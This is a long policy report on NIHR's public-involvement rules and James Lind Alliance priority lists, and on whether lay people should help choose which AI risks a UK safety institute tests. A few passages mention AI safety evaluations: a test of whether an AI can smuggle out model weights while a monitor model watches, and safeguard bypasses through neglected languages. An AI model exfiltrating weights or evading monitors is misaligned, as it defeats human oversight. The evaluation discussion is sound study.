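The previous rates dated from 2009, so a rise of 10% falls far short of inflation. In *Why we updated our co-production payment rates and what it means* (2026), the Centre for Care, an NIHR-funded research centre, reports that it had already asked its funders for permission to raise its own rates in line with inflation, and that they agreed.

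NIHR expects the researchers it funds to pay the new rates, but existing projects had set their budgets before the rise. The University of York advises the leaders of these projects to ask NIHR for help, perhaps by moving money from other non-staff costs, and says they should not need to cut the involvement they had planned. The Sheffield centre instead kept the £25 rate for projects awarded before the change, so two people doing the same work for the centre could receive different pay.

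The requirements vary in force:

| What NIHR asks | Status |
|---|---|
| Design the study inclusively and cost this work | Condition for new domestic programme awards since 27 November 2024 |
| Justify how the design deals with sex and gender | Condition for domestic programmes since 10 November 2025 |
| Name a budgeted involvement lead | Mandatory in applications |
| Involve the public in the study | Strong expectation; applicants who do not must explain why |
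| Pay contributors at the new rates | Expectation |
| Study a question that patients have prioritised | Optional, except in calls set aside for such questions |

### Who helps to set the agenda

NIHR has both researcher-led funding, where scientists propose their own questions, and commissioned calls, where NIHR names a subject and invites bids. Commissioned calls give the public more chance to influence the agenda, because NIHR chooses the subject before any researcher applies.

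The public competes with health bodies for influence over NIHR's research topics, however. *Early Market Engagement*, a document for possible contractors on the government's procurement website, Contracts Finder, describes how the system works. NIHR staff collect suggestions for topics and run a National Partner Hub, which asks the health department, NHS England and NICE, the body that advises the health service on treatments, what evidence they need. The hub writes commissioning briefs with these organisations and has a fast track for priority topics. The government says in the same document that the purpose of JLA partnerships is to make funders "aware of the issues that matter most" to the people who use research, which is a much smaller role than helping to write the briefs.

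Members of the public also sit on NIHR's funding boards and commissioning panels, according to Oxford. They can argue on the panels about which subjects deserve a call for bids, and they help the boards choose among the bids. Their presence does not show how much influence they have. In a 2022 review of inclusion in its public partnerships, NIHR recommended strengthening the role of public contributors on funding panels and committees.

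The rolling JLA calls have the most direct link to patients' priorities, because applicants must address a question from a partnership. A *Research Funding Bulletin* (2026) from Doncaster and Bassetlaw Teaching Hospitals listed these calls in June 2026 under three NIHR programmes. One funds research on how to organise services, another funds studies comparing treatments with the best alternatives, and the third funds tests of whether treatments that have shown early promise work. MESA's *NIHR Call for Applications* (2026) lists a JLA call with a deadline of 5 August under a fourth programme, which funds large groups of linked studies.

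Eligibility for these calls can be wide or narrow. In *Research for Patient Benefit March 2025*, NIHR invited bids on any JLA priority, provided the bids suited the programme and followed a separate specification. The October 2025 call in Health and Care Research Wales' *Programme Grants for Applied Research* (2025) was also open to any JLA priority, but only within a ring-fenced competition for under-represented disciplines and specialisms, so a question that patients ranked first might not have qualified.

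### From a Top 10 to an award

For example, after the charity Marie Curie led a revision of the palliative care Top 10 in 2025, NIHR's programme for comparing treatments invited studies based on it. According to Edinburgh Neuroscience's *NIHR James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships (rolling call)*, NIHR had already asked for research on the top priority, care for people with dementia, and was still interested in it. NIHR added four more priorities: the skills that staff need to help people die well at home (ranked third), the needs of people with several conditions (fifth), the skills that carers need at home (seventh) and the needs of people who live alone or are isolated (tenth).

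The new call therefore covered half the list and did not follow its order, since it included the tenth priority but not the second. NIHR may deal with the other questions elsewhere. But NIHR, not the patients and clinicians at the workshop, decided which questions to put to researchers in this call.

NIHR also began turning the priorities into possible studies. For people with several conditions, it suggested studies on managing polypharmacy (taking many medicines at once). For isolated people, it suggested evaluating the physical, cognitive and emotional effects of isolation and ways to reduce them. Researchers could also propose other studies that addressed the priority.

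Researchers then choose a question, design a study and submit an outline, and the involvement and inclusion rules apply as they would to any other bid. NIHR shortlists the outlines, invites full applications and decides which to fund. For example, it opened another commissioned call from the same programme, *What are the social and mental wellbeing benefits of intergenerational practises* (2025), on 8 May 2025. It closed the outline stage on 27 November, and planned to shortlist in January 2026 and announce its decision in June, about 13 months after the call opened. A partnership usually takes 12 to 18 months, so at that pace patients would wait more than two years from the start of the partnership for an award, even if a call opened the day they published their list. The study would come after that.

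### How far applicants comply

Researchers now routinely report public involvement. The Health Research Authority, which oversees research ethics committees in England, looks each year at a sample of studies approved by committees across the UK. In its *Public involvement data analysis report 2025* (2026), 348 of 416 studies (84%) reported that they had involved the public or would do so. The figure was 74% in 2023 and 84% in 2024, according to its *New report shows levels of public involvement in health and social care* (2026). Non-commercial studies reported involvement more often than commercial ones, at 92% against 69%.

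In the 2025 sample, 76% of studies reported public involvement in design, but only 28% in managing the research and 20% in analysing the results. Among studies that reported any involvement, about a quarter involved the public in analysis, much the same as in the *Public involvement IRAS data analysis report 2024* (2025). Researchers mostly seem to consult people early and then analyse the data without them.

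These numbers cover all funders and are based on what applicants wrote, including plans. The Health Research Authority did not check whether the meetings took place or whether anyone's advice changed the study. Researchers also report involvement less often when they publish. A review of 1,000 articles in ten general medical journals, summarised in a Health Research Authority bulletin, found that the share reporting involvement rose from zero in 2000 to 38% in 2024. The 84% and the 38% are not directly comparable, because journals publish work from many countries and the studies began years earlier.

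Small audits have looked more closely at the substance of involvement. For one audit on sexual health, 18 contacts at local services and five research projects completed a questionnaire. According to Physician's Weekly, practice varied widely, some respondents confused involvement with qualitative research, and some plans lacked goals. The audit was too small to show much about NIHR's applicants as a whole. NIHR's inclusion condition is less than two years old, so most studies under it will not have finished.

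Critics call involvement tokenistic when researchers consult people only for appearances. NIHR's advisers accept that this happens. The *RDS Guide to PPI* from NIHR Research Design Service South East tells applicants that involvement should not be "a confirmatory exercise" to get a quote for a grant application. Learning for Involvement, NIHR's training site, warns that adding a member of the public as a co-applicant can look tokenistic if the application does not explain what that person will do.

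NIHR has responded by asking for more evidence, such as a named lead, a budget and an account of what changed, and by having public contributors judge it. This makes it harder to get away with an empty statement, but it works less well when the statement is well written, because the panel reads the applicant's account of the meeting and does not hear from the patients who were there. Even sincere involvement in a study does not address the complaint that the researcher picked the wrong question. The Cambridge centre suggests that applicants mention that their contributors "agreed it was important", which falls well short of letting contributors choose the question.

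### Applying such a rule to a body that does its own testing

NIHR can enforce its rules because researchers want its money and it can turn them down. The AI Security Institute builds and runs many of its tests with its own staff. If the institute copied NIHR's conditions, they would apply to any outside projects it paid for, but not to its own work on cyber attacks or criminal requests.

The institute could instead tell its own teams to involve the public. A team working on fraud might learn from victims how criminals had won their trust, and write more realistic tests. But the institute would already have chosen the subject, and the victims would be helping to design the test, which the proposal leaves to specialists. There would also be no outside funder to refuse the money if the team ignored the victims.

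To give the public a say in an AI safety institute's evaluation agenda, a rule would have to bind the people who approve the agenda, and its wording would matter. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which funds research across all subjects, says that it involves the public "where meaningful and appropriate". Under a rule like that, the institute could decide that secrecy made involvement inappropriate for most of its work. UKRI is stricter in a programme on health inequalities, whose funding panel has equal numbers of academics and people with lived experience. The institute could give lay people half the seats on a committee that approves its agenda, but the rule would also have to cover ministers, who could otherwise overrule the committee.

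## Three views on who should choose the AI risks to evaluate

A rule that let lay people help choose which risks an AI safety institute evaluates would take some of that choice away from ministers, officials and technical staff. Some people think those groups should keep all of it. Others want the public to help choose the risks while specialists run the tests. A few want the public to make decisions that an institute could not overrule.

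These positions come mostly from related debates about what AI safety covers or how companies should consult the public. Few people have written about evaluation agendas, and nobody appears to have proposed the JLA's method for an AI safety institute by name. The closest work in health research, *Public governance of medical artificial intelligence research in the UK* (McKay, Williams and colleagues, 2022), predates AI safety institutes and is about how the public could help govern research that trains AI on medical databases. According to a University of Oxford summary, McKay and colleagues looked at citizen forums, patient involvement groups and lay members of the committees that control access to data. Each had strengths, but they could not support one another, so McKay and colleagues proposed a combined model.

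### The case for specialists and ministers

People who want government to choose the risks argue that the public has no experience of some of them. Patients can tell researchers what arthritis is like, but nobody has lived through a permanent loss of control over an AI system. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the AI Security Institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in November 2026 about AI systems that might build their successors without human involvement. The institute told him that this prospect had come a lot closer in recent months and that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. A survey that asks people about their own experience could record only their worry about such risks.

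Specialists have ways to look for accidents that have not happened yet. The AI Security Institute says its autonomous systems team borrows methods from the nuclear and aviation industries. One is fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from an accident and work backwards through the failures that would have to come before it. The team then breaks each dangerous ability into smaller ones and builds tests for them. One test checks whether an AI system can smuggle out a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, while doing a legitimate job as a second model watches for cheating. Few lay people would think of that test or the risk behind it.

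Some of the evidence is also secret, and the institute's partners in the police and national security cannot share it at a public meeting. According to All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, the institute also keeps some details of its methods confidential so that nobody can game its tests. A lay panel that had not seen the intelligence on biological weapons might rank that risk far too low or far too high without being able to tell.

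Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, argue that the institute should concentrate on work where it adds unique value and avoid overstretching its technical staff. Its access to unreleased models is scarce and insecure because it depends on the companies' goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe how, in September 2026, the White House asked the leading companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them. The institute regained access after 17 days. On this argument, the institute should spend its limited time with unreleased models on questions that no university could answer, even if a public panel would prefer others.

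Ministers add that they already represent the public. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham said that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public", and he announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. Peter Kyle had made a similar point when he renamed the institute, saying that the main job of any government is to keep its citizens safe (Fortune, 2025). On this argument, voters choose ministers, ministers set the institute's direction, and Parliament can question ministers about it, so a lay panel would add a second, weaker line of accountability.

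Specialists outside the AI Security Institute have chosen priorities that overlap heavily with its domains. Qazinform's *Turing Institute urges action on frontier AI risks* reports that the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, named five priority threats in 2026: cyber attacks, democratic instability, misaligned AI, loss of meaningful human control, and chemical and biological misuse. This agreement gives some support to the AI Security Institute's list, although the two bodies draw on the same small community of researchers.

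### What critics say about that arrangement

Critics reply that the people now making the choice do not simply follow the evidence. *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (Opinio Juris, 2025) argues that Britain turned away from AI safety in 2025 to align itself with new American priorities, most visibly when both governments refused to sign the statement of that year's Paris summit. The decision to drop bias from the institute's work came in the same month. *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* (The Independent) reports that technology experts saw a pivot from "safety" to "national security".

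Technical judgement is not neutral between risks either. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024), based on conversations with dozens of people who work on evaluations or on safety in other industries, reports that current methods favour some kinds of risk over others and are particularly bad at assessing how AI affects minority communities. Many evaluators also said that current practices suit companies better than the public or regulators, because companies prefer to test for performance and for problems that could embarrass them. If so, an agenda that specialists draw up alone will lean towards harms that are easy to measure in a model and that companies are willing to have measured.

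A defender of the present arrangement could answer that governments are supposed to change direction, and that voters can judge at elections whether they were right. A defender could also argue that staying close to Washington protects the institute's access to American models, but the interruption of September 2026 came after the realignment, which counts against this. The argument about elections is better, but a general election settles very little about whether an institute should test for voice-cloning fraud before it tests for biased hiring software.

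The claim that the institute should do what only a government can holds for classified work, but much of the agenda is not classified. In one of the institute's studies, a detective chats with another player and tries to guess their gender, and a chatbot can play either part. The institute also plans to study whether people who take AI advice on health, relationships or careers end up better or worse off. A university could run either study. Cavanaugh and Camilleri themselves want the institute to help build a British market for AI testing, which they accept would need a wider mandate. Several agendas would offer "unique value", so someone still has to choose among them.

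### The case for sharing the choice

The view closest to the James Lind Alliance's is that the public should help choose the risks and specialists should do the testing. The first argument for this view is that ranking harms is partly a value judgement, and technical training gives nobody special authority on values. Two equally competent engineers could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether ten thousand small frauds matter more than a slight chance of a long power cut.

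Ministers can make value judgements too, so it does not necessarily follow that lay people should decide. Supporters of public involvement therefore also argue that the people affected are owed a say. Computer Weekly reports that Georgina Aitkenhead, a research associate at the Alan Turing Institute, applied the disability rights slogan "Nothing about us without us" to AI. She took it to mean that institutions should not do things that affect people unless those people help set the priorities. The Ada Lovelace Institute says it was founded on the same idea, that decisions about AI are not legitimate without the views and experiences of the people it affects most.

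The next claim is that members of the public bring knowledge from their own lives. In Connected by Data's *Beyond Tech Experts* (2025), five members of a public advisory panel wrote that they were not technology experts but were "experts in our own lives". The panel had advised Public Voices in AI, a British research programme, for about a year. Its members included a retired librarian, a full-time carer and an engineering manager for a heating company. They worried most about schools adopting AI without enough thought for young learners. They also discussed older people who might lose human contact when services bring in AI, and the particular reasons people in South Asian communities might have to trust or distrust AI in healthcare.

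None of the AI Security Institute's six domain definitions mentions education, so the lay group raised at least one concern that the specialists' headings left out. This is weak evidence, however, because the panel wanted a voice in how organisations build and use AI and did not ask to choose an institute's tests. Its members had also spent a year learning about AI in a programme designed to promote public voices, so people recruited in the street might have said something different.

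Supporters also point out that the public pays. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece from September 2026, puts the British institute's funding at £240 million in 2025, with an annual budget of about £66 million, against $10 million a year for its American counterpart. The following month the government promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The funding argument is the weakest part of the supporters' case. Taxpayers also fund submarines, but few people think a lay panel should choose where they patrol. Public funding gives people a good claim to know what an institute tests and why, but supporters need the arguments about values and knowledge to justify giving the public a share in the decision.

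### The listening session of September 2024

In the United States, outside advice had got as far as a listening session before politics intervened. Staff and leaders of the US AI Safety Institute attended the session on 13 September 2024 at the Institute for Advanced Study, a research centre in Princeton. Its purpose was to collect views on research and testing before the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes two months later. The published summary, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (Institute for Advanced Study, 2024), does not attribute remarks to individuals.

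The participants asked the US institute to work on a "spectrum of risks". They accepted that threats to national security and cybersecurity could have far-reaching effects, but also wanted the institute to cover harms AI was already causing. Some named bias in language models and failures of AI in critical infrastructure such as the water supply. They recommended that outside groups help map the harms and that the institute develop standard forms for reporting them, so that independent analysts could study the pooled results. Governments might pay civil society groups to respond.

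They also argued that a narrow group of testers would miss things. Researchers who study how communities use language could help test models in languages that AI developers have neglected. In some of those languages, a model's misunderstandings might let a user get past its safeguards, a security problem that an English-speaking security team could easily overlook.

All of this supports a wider agenda, but it does much less to support lay involvement, because no lay people seem to have taken part. The summary lists 15 participating organisations, mostly universities and research bodies, including Stanford, Princeton and RAND. The others included civil society groups such as the Mozilla Foundation and the National Fair Housing Alliance, which campaigns against housing discrimination in the US. The host called the event an expert consultation. A campaign group may represent the people it serves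 well, but the JLA would not count a charity's policy officer as a patient.

The moderators were not neutral either. One of them, Alondra Nelson, had already written *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023) with the philosopher Seth Lazar. They argued that governments and companies were basing research priorities on a technical agenda that could not answer critical questions, and called for a sociotechnical approach, which looks at AI together with the people and institutions around it. Like the session itself, that approach would bring in social scientists alongside engineers, but would not by itself give anyone else a say.

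Some participants objected to asking people to list harms, and wanted governments to ask instead how AI is changing who holds power. A JLA partnership begins by asking people what troubles them, so it would draw the same objection. Someone who has lost money to a scam can describe the scam, but may have little to say about why three or four companies control the technology.

Nine months later, after a new administration had taken office, the US government renamed the institute and directed it towards national security. The participants had no way to prevent this.

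### The objection from familiar harms

The most serious difficulty with a shared choice is that lay people know some harms much better than others. A public panel might fill the agenda with scams, deepfakes and lost jobs, and leave out the rare disasters that governments set up these institutes to study. That would be understandable, since panel members are asked to draw on their experience.

Supporters can reply that patients don't decide alone in the JLA process, because clinicians have half the vote. An institute could likewise give specialists half the vote, brief everyone on risks that nobody has experienced, and keep part of its budget for classified work outside the process. Surveys of how people rank AI risks can help show whether the public would neglect rare disasters.

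People are also starting to experience AI risks they had not met before. Burnham said in November 2026 that there was evidence AI had assisted an attack that forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline. He also said that Britain had seen more AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months. If he was right, specialists are no longer the only people who can imagine an AI-assisted attack on a public service. People who could not reach the department that week know how the outage affected them, though they could not have said how the attackers got in.

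### The case for real decision power

Some critics think that advice on priorities would change very little, because an organisation that may ignore advice will follow it only when doing so is easy. The Odyssean Institute, which is developing its own process for public deliberation, makes this case in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Its main example is OpenAI, which in 2023 paid ten teams to experiment with public input into how AI should behave. The company kept all the power to decide, and the experiments had no connection with its decisions about releasing models. The institute compares the programme to market research and warns that participation becomes symbolic unless it comes with authority.

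A second view concerns consent. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) argues that the moral case for handing a decision to a democratic process is stronger when the decision burdens outsiders, they cannot reasonably opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the expense of the process. An evaluation agenda plausibly meets the first two conditions, because outsiders bear the harm if an institute neglects a risk, and they can't choose a different institute. The third is less certain, because the British institute has no power to stop a release.

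Ovadya and colleagues also offer a scale for how much power an organisation has given up, which they call the Democracy Levels. They borrowed the idea from the levels of automation in self-driving cars. Their own example is a set of rules about AI persuasion. Applied to an evaluation agenda, the levels would look roughly like this:

| Level | What the public process does | What it would mean for an evaluation agenda |
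|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; the organisation decides alone | Staff and ministers write the agenda |
| 1 | Gives advice, when the organisation asks | A panel recommends risks, and the institute interprets the advice as it likes |
| 2 | Writes a full decision, which stands unless the organisation amends or vetoes it by rules set beforehand | The panel's list becomes the agenda unless the institute objects on grounds it published in advance |
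| 3 | Makes a binding decision, within its remit and where feasible | The institute must build tests for the risks the panel chose |
| 4 | Starts automatically when a set condition arises | A new panel meets whenever, say, a new kind of AI system appears |
| 5 | Also decides when and how public processes happen | The panels set their own timetable and rules |

The AI Security Institute is close to level 0, since its agenda does not explain how the public could influence it. A JLA partnership is harder to place because patients and clinicians have real power over the Top 10, which NIHR cannot change. But NIHR can still decide which of the ten to fund, as it did with the revised palliative care list, so from the funder's side the JLA operates at level 1. People who want the public to have decision-making power would say that an AI version needs at least level 2, where the institute has to give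 a reason for every risk it removes.

### How far its supporters go

Ovadya and colleagues are more cautious than this suggests. They call their framework "intentionally agnostic" about which decisions to hand over. Their examples are regulators' rules on relationships between people and AI, and the safety standards a model must meet before a company releases it, but not an institute's choice of tests. They warn that an organisation could bind itself to a bad decision if it moves up the levels while participants are poorly informed or unrepresentative, and that taking on too much at once can backfire. They also ask whether the organisation can bind itself at all. The AI Security Institute probably can't, because ministers can redirect it at any time.

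Collective Constitutional AI is an example of what they have in mind. The AI company Anthropic asked members of the American public to propose and judge principles for a chatbot, then trained a research model on a tidied-up version of them. Ovadya and colleagues count the project as a step from level 0 to level 1, and they note that the company used one of the clauses to train a model it released. The Odyssean Institute thinks the project shows how little the participants had been told. The statements it produced included "AI should be more convenient" and "AI should be controlled and have limits", which are too vague to design a test from. The Institute reasonably blames the organisers, but the example also shows why participants should not get binding power until the process works.

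The stronger demand, that the public should run evaluations itself, has less support. Participants at the Princeton session wanted governments to reconsider who counts as an expert evaluator, but they meant linguists, anthropologists and people who study surveillance or mining. Some of OpenAI's ten teams tried community-led red teaming, in which people outside the company try to make a model misbehave. This could find faults that professionals miss, but it would not show whether a model can help make a nerve agent, and no one would want volunteers to test for that.

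The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich rejects the whole approach. The Odyssean Institute quotes his view that democratising AI in this way is "resource intensive" and "morally myopic", and that governments would do better to make their administrative and executive processes more democratic. For an evaluation agenda, that might mean publishing the criteria with their weights, and explaining changes of direction to a parliamentary committee before making them. Both would be cheaper than a panel, but neither would give officials a concern they had not already thought of, like the one about young learners.

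A panel's binding power would also have a practical limit, because companies can refuse access. In 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute reported that three of the four main developers had not given the British institute the early access it had asked for. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted Parliament to let the British institute compel access and block dangerous releases. Until Parliament does so, a panel could decide which risks the British institute must evaluate, but the institute could not make companies cooperate.

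### Who would stand in the patient's place

Every version of public involvement has to settle whom to involve, a question that health researchers rarely have to ask. A JLA partnership on asthma invites people with asthma, their carers and the clinicians who treat them. No diagnosis identifies the people AI affects, and at least four groups might take the patient's place.

Users are the easiest to find. They know how chatbots behave over months of ordinary conversation, which matters for risks such as over-reliance or emotional attachment. But AI also harms people who don't use it. A fraudster can clone the voice of a man who has no computer and use it to steal from his mother. The Princeton session's summary refers to "impacted non-users" for this reason, and some members of the Public Voices panel had chosen not to own a smartphone.

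People already harmed by AI are the closest equivalent to patients. A victim of voice-cloning fraud knows what persuaded her and what the bank did next. Many others don't know that AI was involved. A job applicant rejected by a biased program usually sees only a rejection email. The reporting system that the Princeton participants wanted would help find people who have been harmed, but it would find nobody with experience of the risks in the institute's letter to Burnham. An agenda that relied on past victims would always be somewhat out of date.

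Frontline workers are in a position more like that of clinicians. Bank fraud investigators, teachers, nurses and the staff who keep hospital computers running can compare many cases, and may notice a change before any victim understands it. But their employers have interests, so an institute would need an equivalent of the JLA's rule against commercial votes, at least for anyone who works for an AI company.

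The last candidate is everyone, because a pandemic or a loss of control would not affect only a particular group, and each citizen therefore has much the same stake. Ovadya and colleagues generally favour processes in which organisers draw a representative group by lot and give it time and information. Such a group resembles a jury more than a priority setting partnership. Its members have a claim to take part because they are equally exposed to the risks, and the argument from lived experience does not support that claim.

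Existing panels on AI in medicine avoid the difficulty because they can still recruit patients. AIDE Project's *Patient and Public Involvement Panel* describes groups in the UK and Japan who advise researchers on AI in healthcare from their own experience of care. An AI safety institute has no such group to turn to. For fraud or emotional dependence, people who have experienced the harm and professionals who deal with it would be fair counterparts to patients and clinicians. A random sample of citizens seems better for choosing between fraud and biological weapons, since nobody has experience of both. An institute that wanted the public's help with its whole agenda might need both kinds of panel, and whoever chose the members would have considerable influence over the result.

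### Where the three views part

Much of the disagreement is about four points. Critics of giving the public only an advisory role doubt that advice changes anything, and the record of patients' priorities in health research is the best place to check. Supporters of public involvement assume that lay people would choose differently from specialists, while defenders of the present arrangement fear that they would choose worse. The proposal to share the choice depends on separating the selection of risks from the technical work of testing for them, which may not be possible. Finally, people who agree on these points can still disagree about whether an institute that must keep secrets, obey ministers and rely on voluntary access to models could run such a process and learn whether it had worked.

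## Whether patient input changed which health questions were studied

The claim that patients have changed health research could mean that they put different questions on research priority lists, that funders then paid for studies of those questions, or that the studies would not have happened without the lists. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a funder can ignore an unusual list or pay for a study of a listed question that it would have funded anyway.

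### What the lists ask for

Crowe and colleagues checked whether the mismatch in knee research held for other conditions. They took the 149 priorities from the first 14 JLA partnerships, which finished between 2007 and 2013 and covered subjects as different as asthma, schizophrenia and cleft lip. They sorted every treatment mentioned in the priorities by type, and did the same for random samples of trials that recruited in the UK and were registered between 2003 and 2012.

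| Source | Treatments mentioned | Drugs, vaccines and biological products | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| JLA priorities | 126 | 23 | 18% |
| Non-commercial trials | 1,069 | 397 | 37% |
| Commercial trials | 798 | 689 | 86% |

The commercial figure is unsurprising, because companies test products they can sell. The non-commercial figure is more informative. Charities and public bodies had no such reason to prefer drugs, yet drugs made up twice as large a share of their trials as of the JLA priorities.

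The true gap may be smaller. Crowe and colleagues compared the partnerships' priorities, on conditions such as tinnitus and pressure ulcers, with trials for any illness, including cancers treated largely with drugs. They also put questions that named no treatment, such as what could reduce weight gain in schizophrenia, in a catch-all group with the non-drug treatments, although the answer might be a drug. The registry holds mostly trials, so it misses other kinds of research on services or education. Three of the five authors had helped to set up the JLA.

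*Priorities of patients, caregivers and health‐care professionals for health research* (Levelink, Voigt‐Barbarowicz and Brütt, 2020) found a similar pattern in a wider set of 34 lists from Western countries, half of them from JLA partnerships. For each list, at least a third of the people ranking the priorities were affected by the condition. Of the 331 priorities analysed, 148 concerned treatment, but only 25 (8%) were specifically about medication, such as side effects or how to take a drug. Another 45 were about which treatment worked best, and the answer to some of these would presumably be a drug. At least four of the lists came from partnerships that Crowe and colleagues had already counted.

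Crocker, Ogden and Moore (2023), in *Priorities for Health and Care Research*, used funders' categories to compare 515 priorities that UK partnerships had published between 2016 and 2020 with spending on health research in 2018. Mental health, reproductive health, and muscle and joint conditions made up a much larger share of the priorities than of the spending, while cancer and infection made up a much smaller share. Managing illness and organising services also made up a larger share of the priorities than of the spending, and the causes of disease a smaller one.

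Crocker and colleagues concluded that partnerships were concentrating on unmet need. That may be right, but a subject's share of the priorities also depends on how many partnerships it has had. The JLA used to leave out questions about causes because funders already paid for that research, so part of the contrast came from its own rules. Shares of questions and shares of money also measure different things, because a drug trial costs far more than a set of interviews.

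### How far patients and clinicians differ

Patients and clinicians wrote these lists together, so the lists alone cannot show how much patients contributed. Clinicians also disagree with researchers, as they did about knee osteoarthritis. A better test is to compare patients' and clinicians' rankings before anyone combines them.

Partnerships that have compared patients' priorities with clinicians' have usually found differences. In type 2 diabetes the gap was so wide that the steering group abandoned the standard scoring. A partnership on bowel cancer in the German-speaking countries received more than 1,100 unanswered questions, and *Top 10 research priorities in colorectal cancer* reports that patients and relatives had different priorities from health professionals. *Is Post-Burn Scarring a Research Priority?* cites an earlier review of JLA partnerships, which found that patients cared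 more about symptoms and what they could still do, while clinicians cared more about managing the disease. This account is second-hand, but it fits the number of non-drug questions on the joint lists.

A lay ranking can be less inclusive than a professional one. *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland* (Sloane, Waterfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how a partnership agreed new priorities for children's emergency care in 2024. Health professionals ranked a question about caring for children with darker skin highly, but members of the public ranked it lower. The steering group noticed that only 13 of the 144 lay respondents (9%) belonged to an ethnic group other than white, while the professionals were more diverse. When it separately analysed the answers of all respondents from those groups, the question came fifth.

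The steering group explained this to the final workshop. Most participants there were again white, and the Top 10 contains no question on skin colour. In this case the professionals' answers reflected a minority's concern better than the lay answers did. Whether lay input widens the range of questions on a list depends on which lay people take part.

### How many listed questions led to research

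The largest count of what happened to JLA priorities is in Tatum's *Translating Research Priorities into Funded Research*, an Oxford master's dissertation that examined 525 questions from Top 10 lists. Tatum could identify follow-up work for 45% of the questions, including 17% that had led to funded research. The rest of the follow-up included outcomes such as a brief for a funding call. An average Top 10 therefore produced one or two funded questions and about four with any follow-up.

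Tatum then found that questions were more likely to lead to funded research if they ranked higher on the list, were about evaluating treatments, or named a group of patients, a treatment, a comparison and an outcome. Priorities that contained a single question were more likely to lead to follow-up work than those that combined several, but about 93% contained only one, which left roughly 40 priorities in the comparison group.

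Tatum's summary lists which associations were statistically significant but not how large they were. It covers tests on many features, including every category of illness, and some of these tests would reach significance by chance. The effect of rank may arise because funders pay attention to the order, or because the questions at the top are the ones that everyone, funders included, already thought important.

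The 17% could also be too low. The questions appear to come from the set that Crocker and colleagues sorted, which dates from 2016 to 2020, so many of the lists were probably only a few years old when Tatum counted. Funding can easily take more than a year to be awarded after a list comes out, even when a funder issues a call for that list immediately. Not all partnerships keep records, so any count could also miss some awards.

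Lay people seem to add most when they ask about services, coping and daily life, but those questions are often broad. If funders prefer fully specified questions that already look like a trial, much of what patients contributed may be lost between the priority list and funding. The experience of early partnerships supports this. Staley and Crowe (2019), in *More than a Top 10*, quote the leader of a partnership that took place when the JLA dealt only with treatments. The leader thought that writing the questions in the four-part form had made them "instantly fundable".

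Most of the evidence starts from a list of priorities and looks for matching studies. Bish, Gibson and colleagues (August 2026), in *Does Current United Kingdom Childhood Cancer Research Address the James Lind Alliance*, instead set out to start from the grants. To find gaps, they planned to map UK funders' childhood cancer grants against the 23 topics that children, survivors, families and professionals had chosen. This is a stricter check on the funders, who had said they were committed to addressing all 23 topics. But mapping of this kind cannot show that the list led anyone to award a grant, because a grant may match a topic without having anything to do with the list.

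### What researchers and funders did with the lists

Counting matches also leaves out how people used the lists. The best evidence on this comes from the 20 interviews mentioned earlier, which covered 25 partnerships. For *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?*, Staley, Crowe and colleagues (2020) interviewed 13 people who had led partnerships, three patients, three researchers and one manager at a public funder.

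Researchers tended to cite a Top 10 to support studies they had already planned. One described it as useful for the part of an application that explains why the research is needed. No interviewee reported a researcher changing plans to take up a listed question, or dropping a subject because it was missing from a list. Some interviewees worried that researchers could claim a favourite idea fitted a broad priority, and charity funders were unsure how reviewers checked such claims.

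This is fairly strong evidence that nobody ever changed course, though a sample of three researchers cannot prove it. The sample leaned towards people who might have seen such a change. The interviewers advertised for researchers who had worked with JLA priorities, and the 13 leaders had every reason to mention anyone who had changed course. Staley and Crowe had both worked for the JLA, so any bias would probably have made the account more favourable.

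However, a Top 10 list can matter even if it only influences researchers who were already interested in a listed subject. Some said that a list gave them the confidence to keep applying for a grant, which made a difference if they would otherwise have given up.

Funders treated the lists as one influence among several. The public funder's manager told Staley and Crowe that the organisation also considered its remit, its reviewers' comments and the needs of the health service. It did not measure its calls against JLA priorities. A senior staff member at another funder claimed never to have seen a Top 10 that the partnership's leader had sent twice. None of the charities in the interviews had decided to fund only JLA priorities. One university-based leader defended this because patients and clinicians would never raise some potentially important basic science questions.

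Some priority lists led to funding. Because of a partnership on childhood disability, NIHR issued a call for research on managing continence problems and then funded a study. Parkinson's UK worked with Marie Curie and other charities whose partnerships had also listed incontinence. The partnership on mild to moderate hearing loss traced nine projects to its priorities, but these included studentships, fellowships, reviews of existing research and a small preliminary study. Counting projects would give each of these the same weight as a full trial.

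### What made follow-through likelier

A partnership's priorities were more likely to be studied if it had a strong sponsor. The partnerships on eczema and on cellulitis, a skin infection, are useful to compare because the same person led both. Eczema had a patient society to keep up the pressure for research. Cellulitis can follow from many other conditions and had no such organisation, so the work lost momentum after the partnership published its Top 10 priorities. By that point, many partnerships had run out of money and their steering groups were exhausted.

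Inviting a funder to sit on the steering group or lend a meeting room did not secure its support. Staley and colleagues found it more valuable to work with funders after publication, for example by writing a funding call together. A funder's manager agreed, and wanted staff to observe one or two workshops and then spend their time discussing with partnership leaders what the priorities meant. Diabetes UK had involved outside partners from the start because it hoped to issue joint calls.

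Funders also had to see a subject as their responsibility. Some priorities were nobody's responsibility because they were too expensive for one funder or needed a kind of research it did not support. The most successful partnerships were often led by a charity with its own research budget, which could issue calls for proposals, add the priorities to its strategy or use them to judge applications. One leader said the charity's trustees now expected regular reports on all ten priorities.

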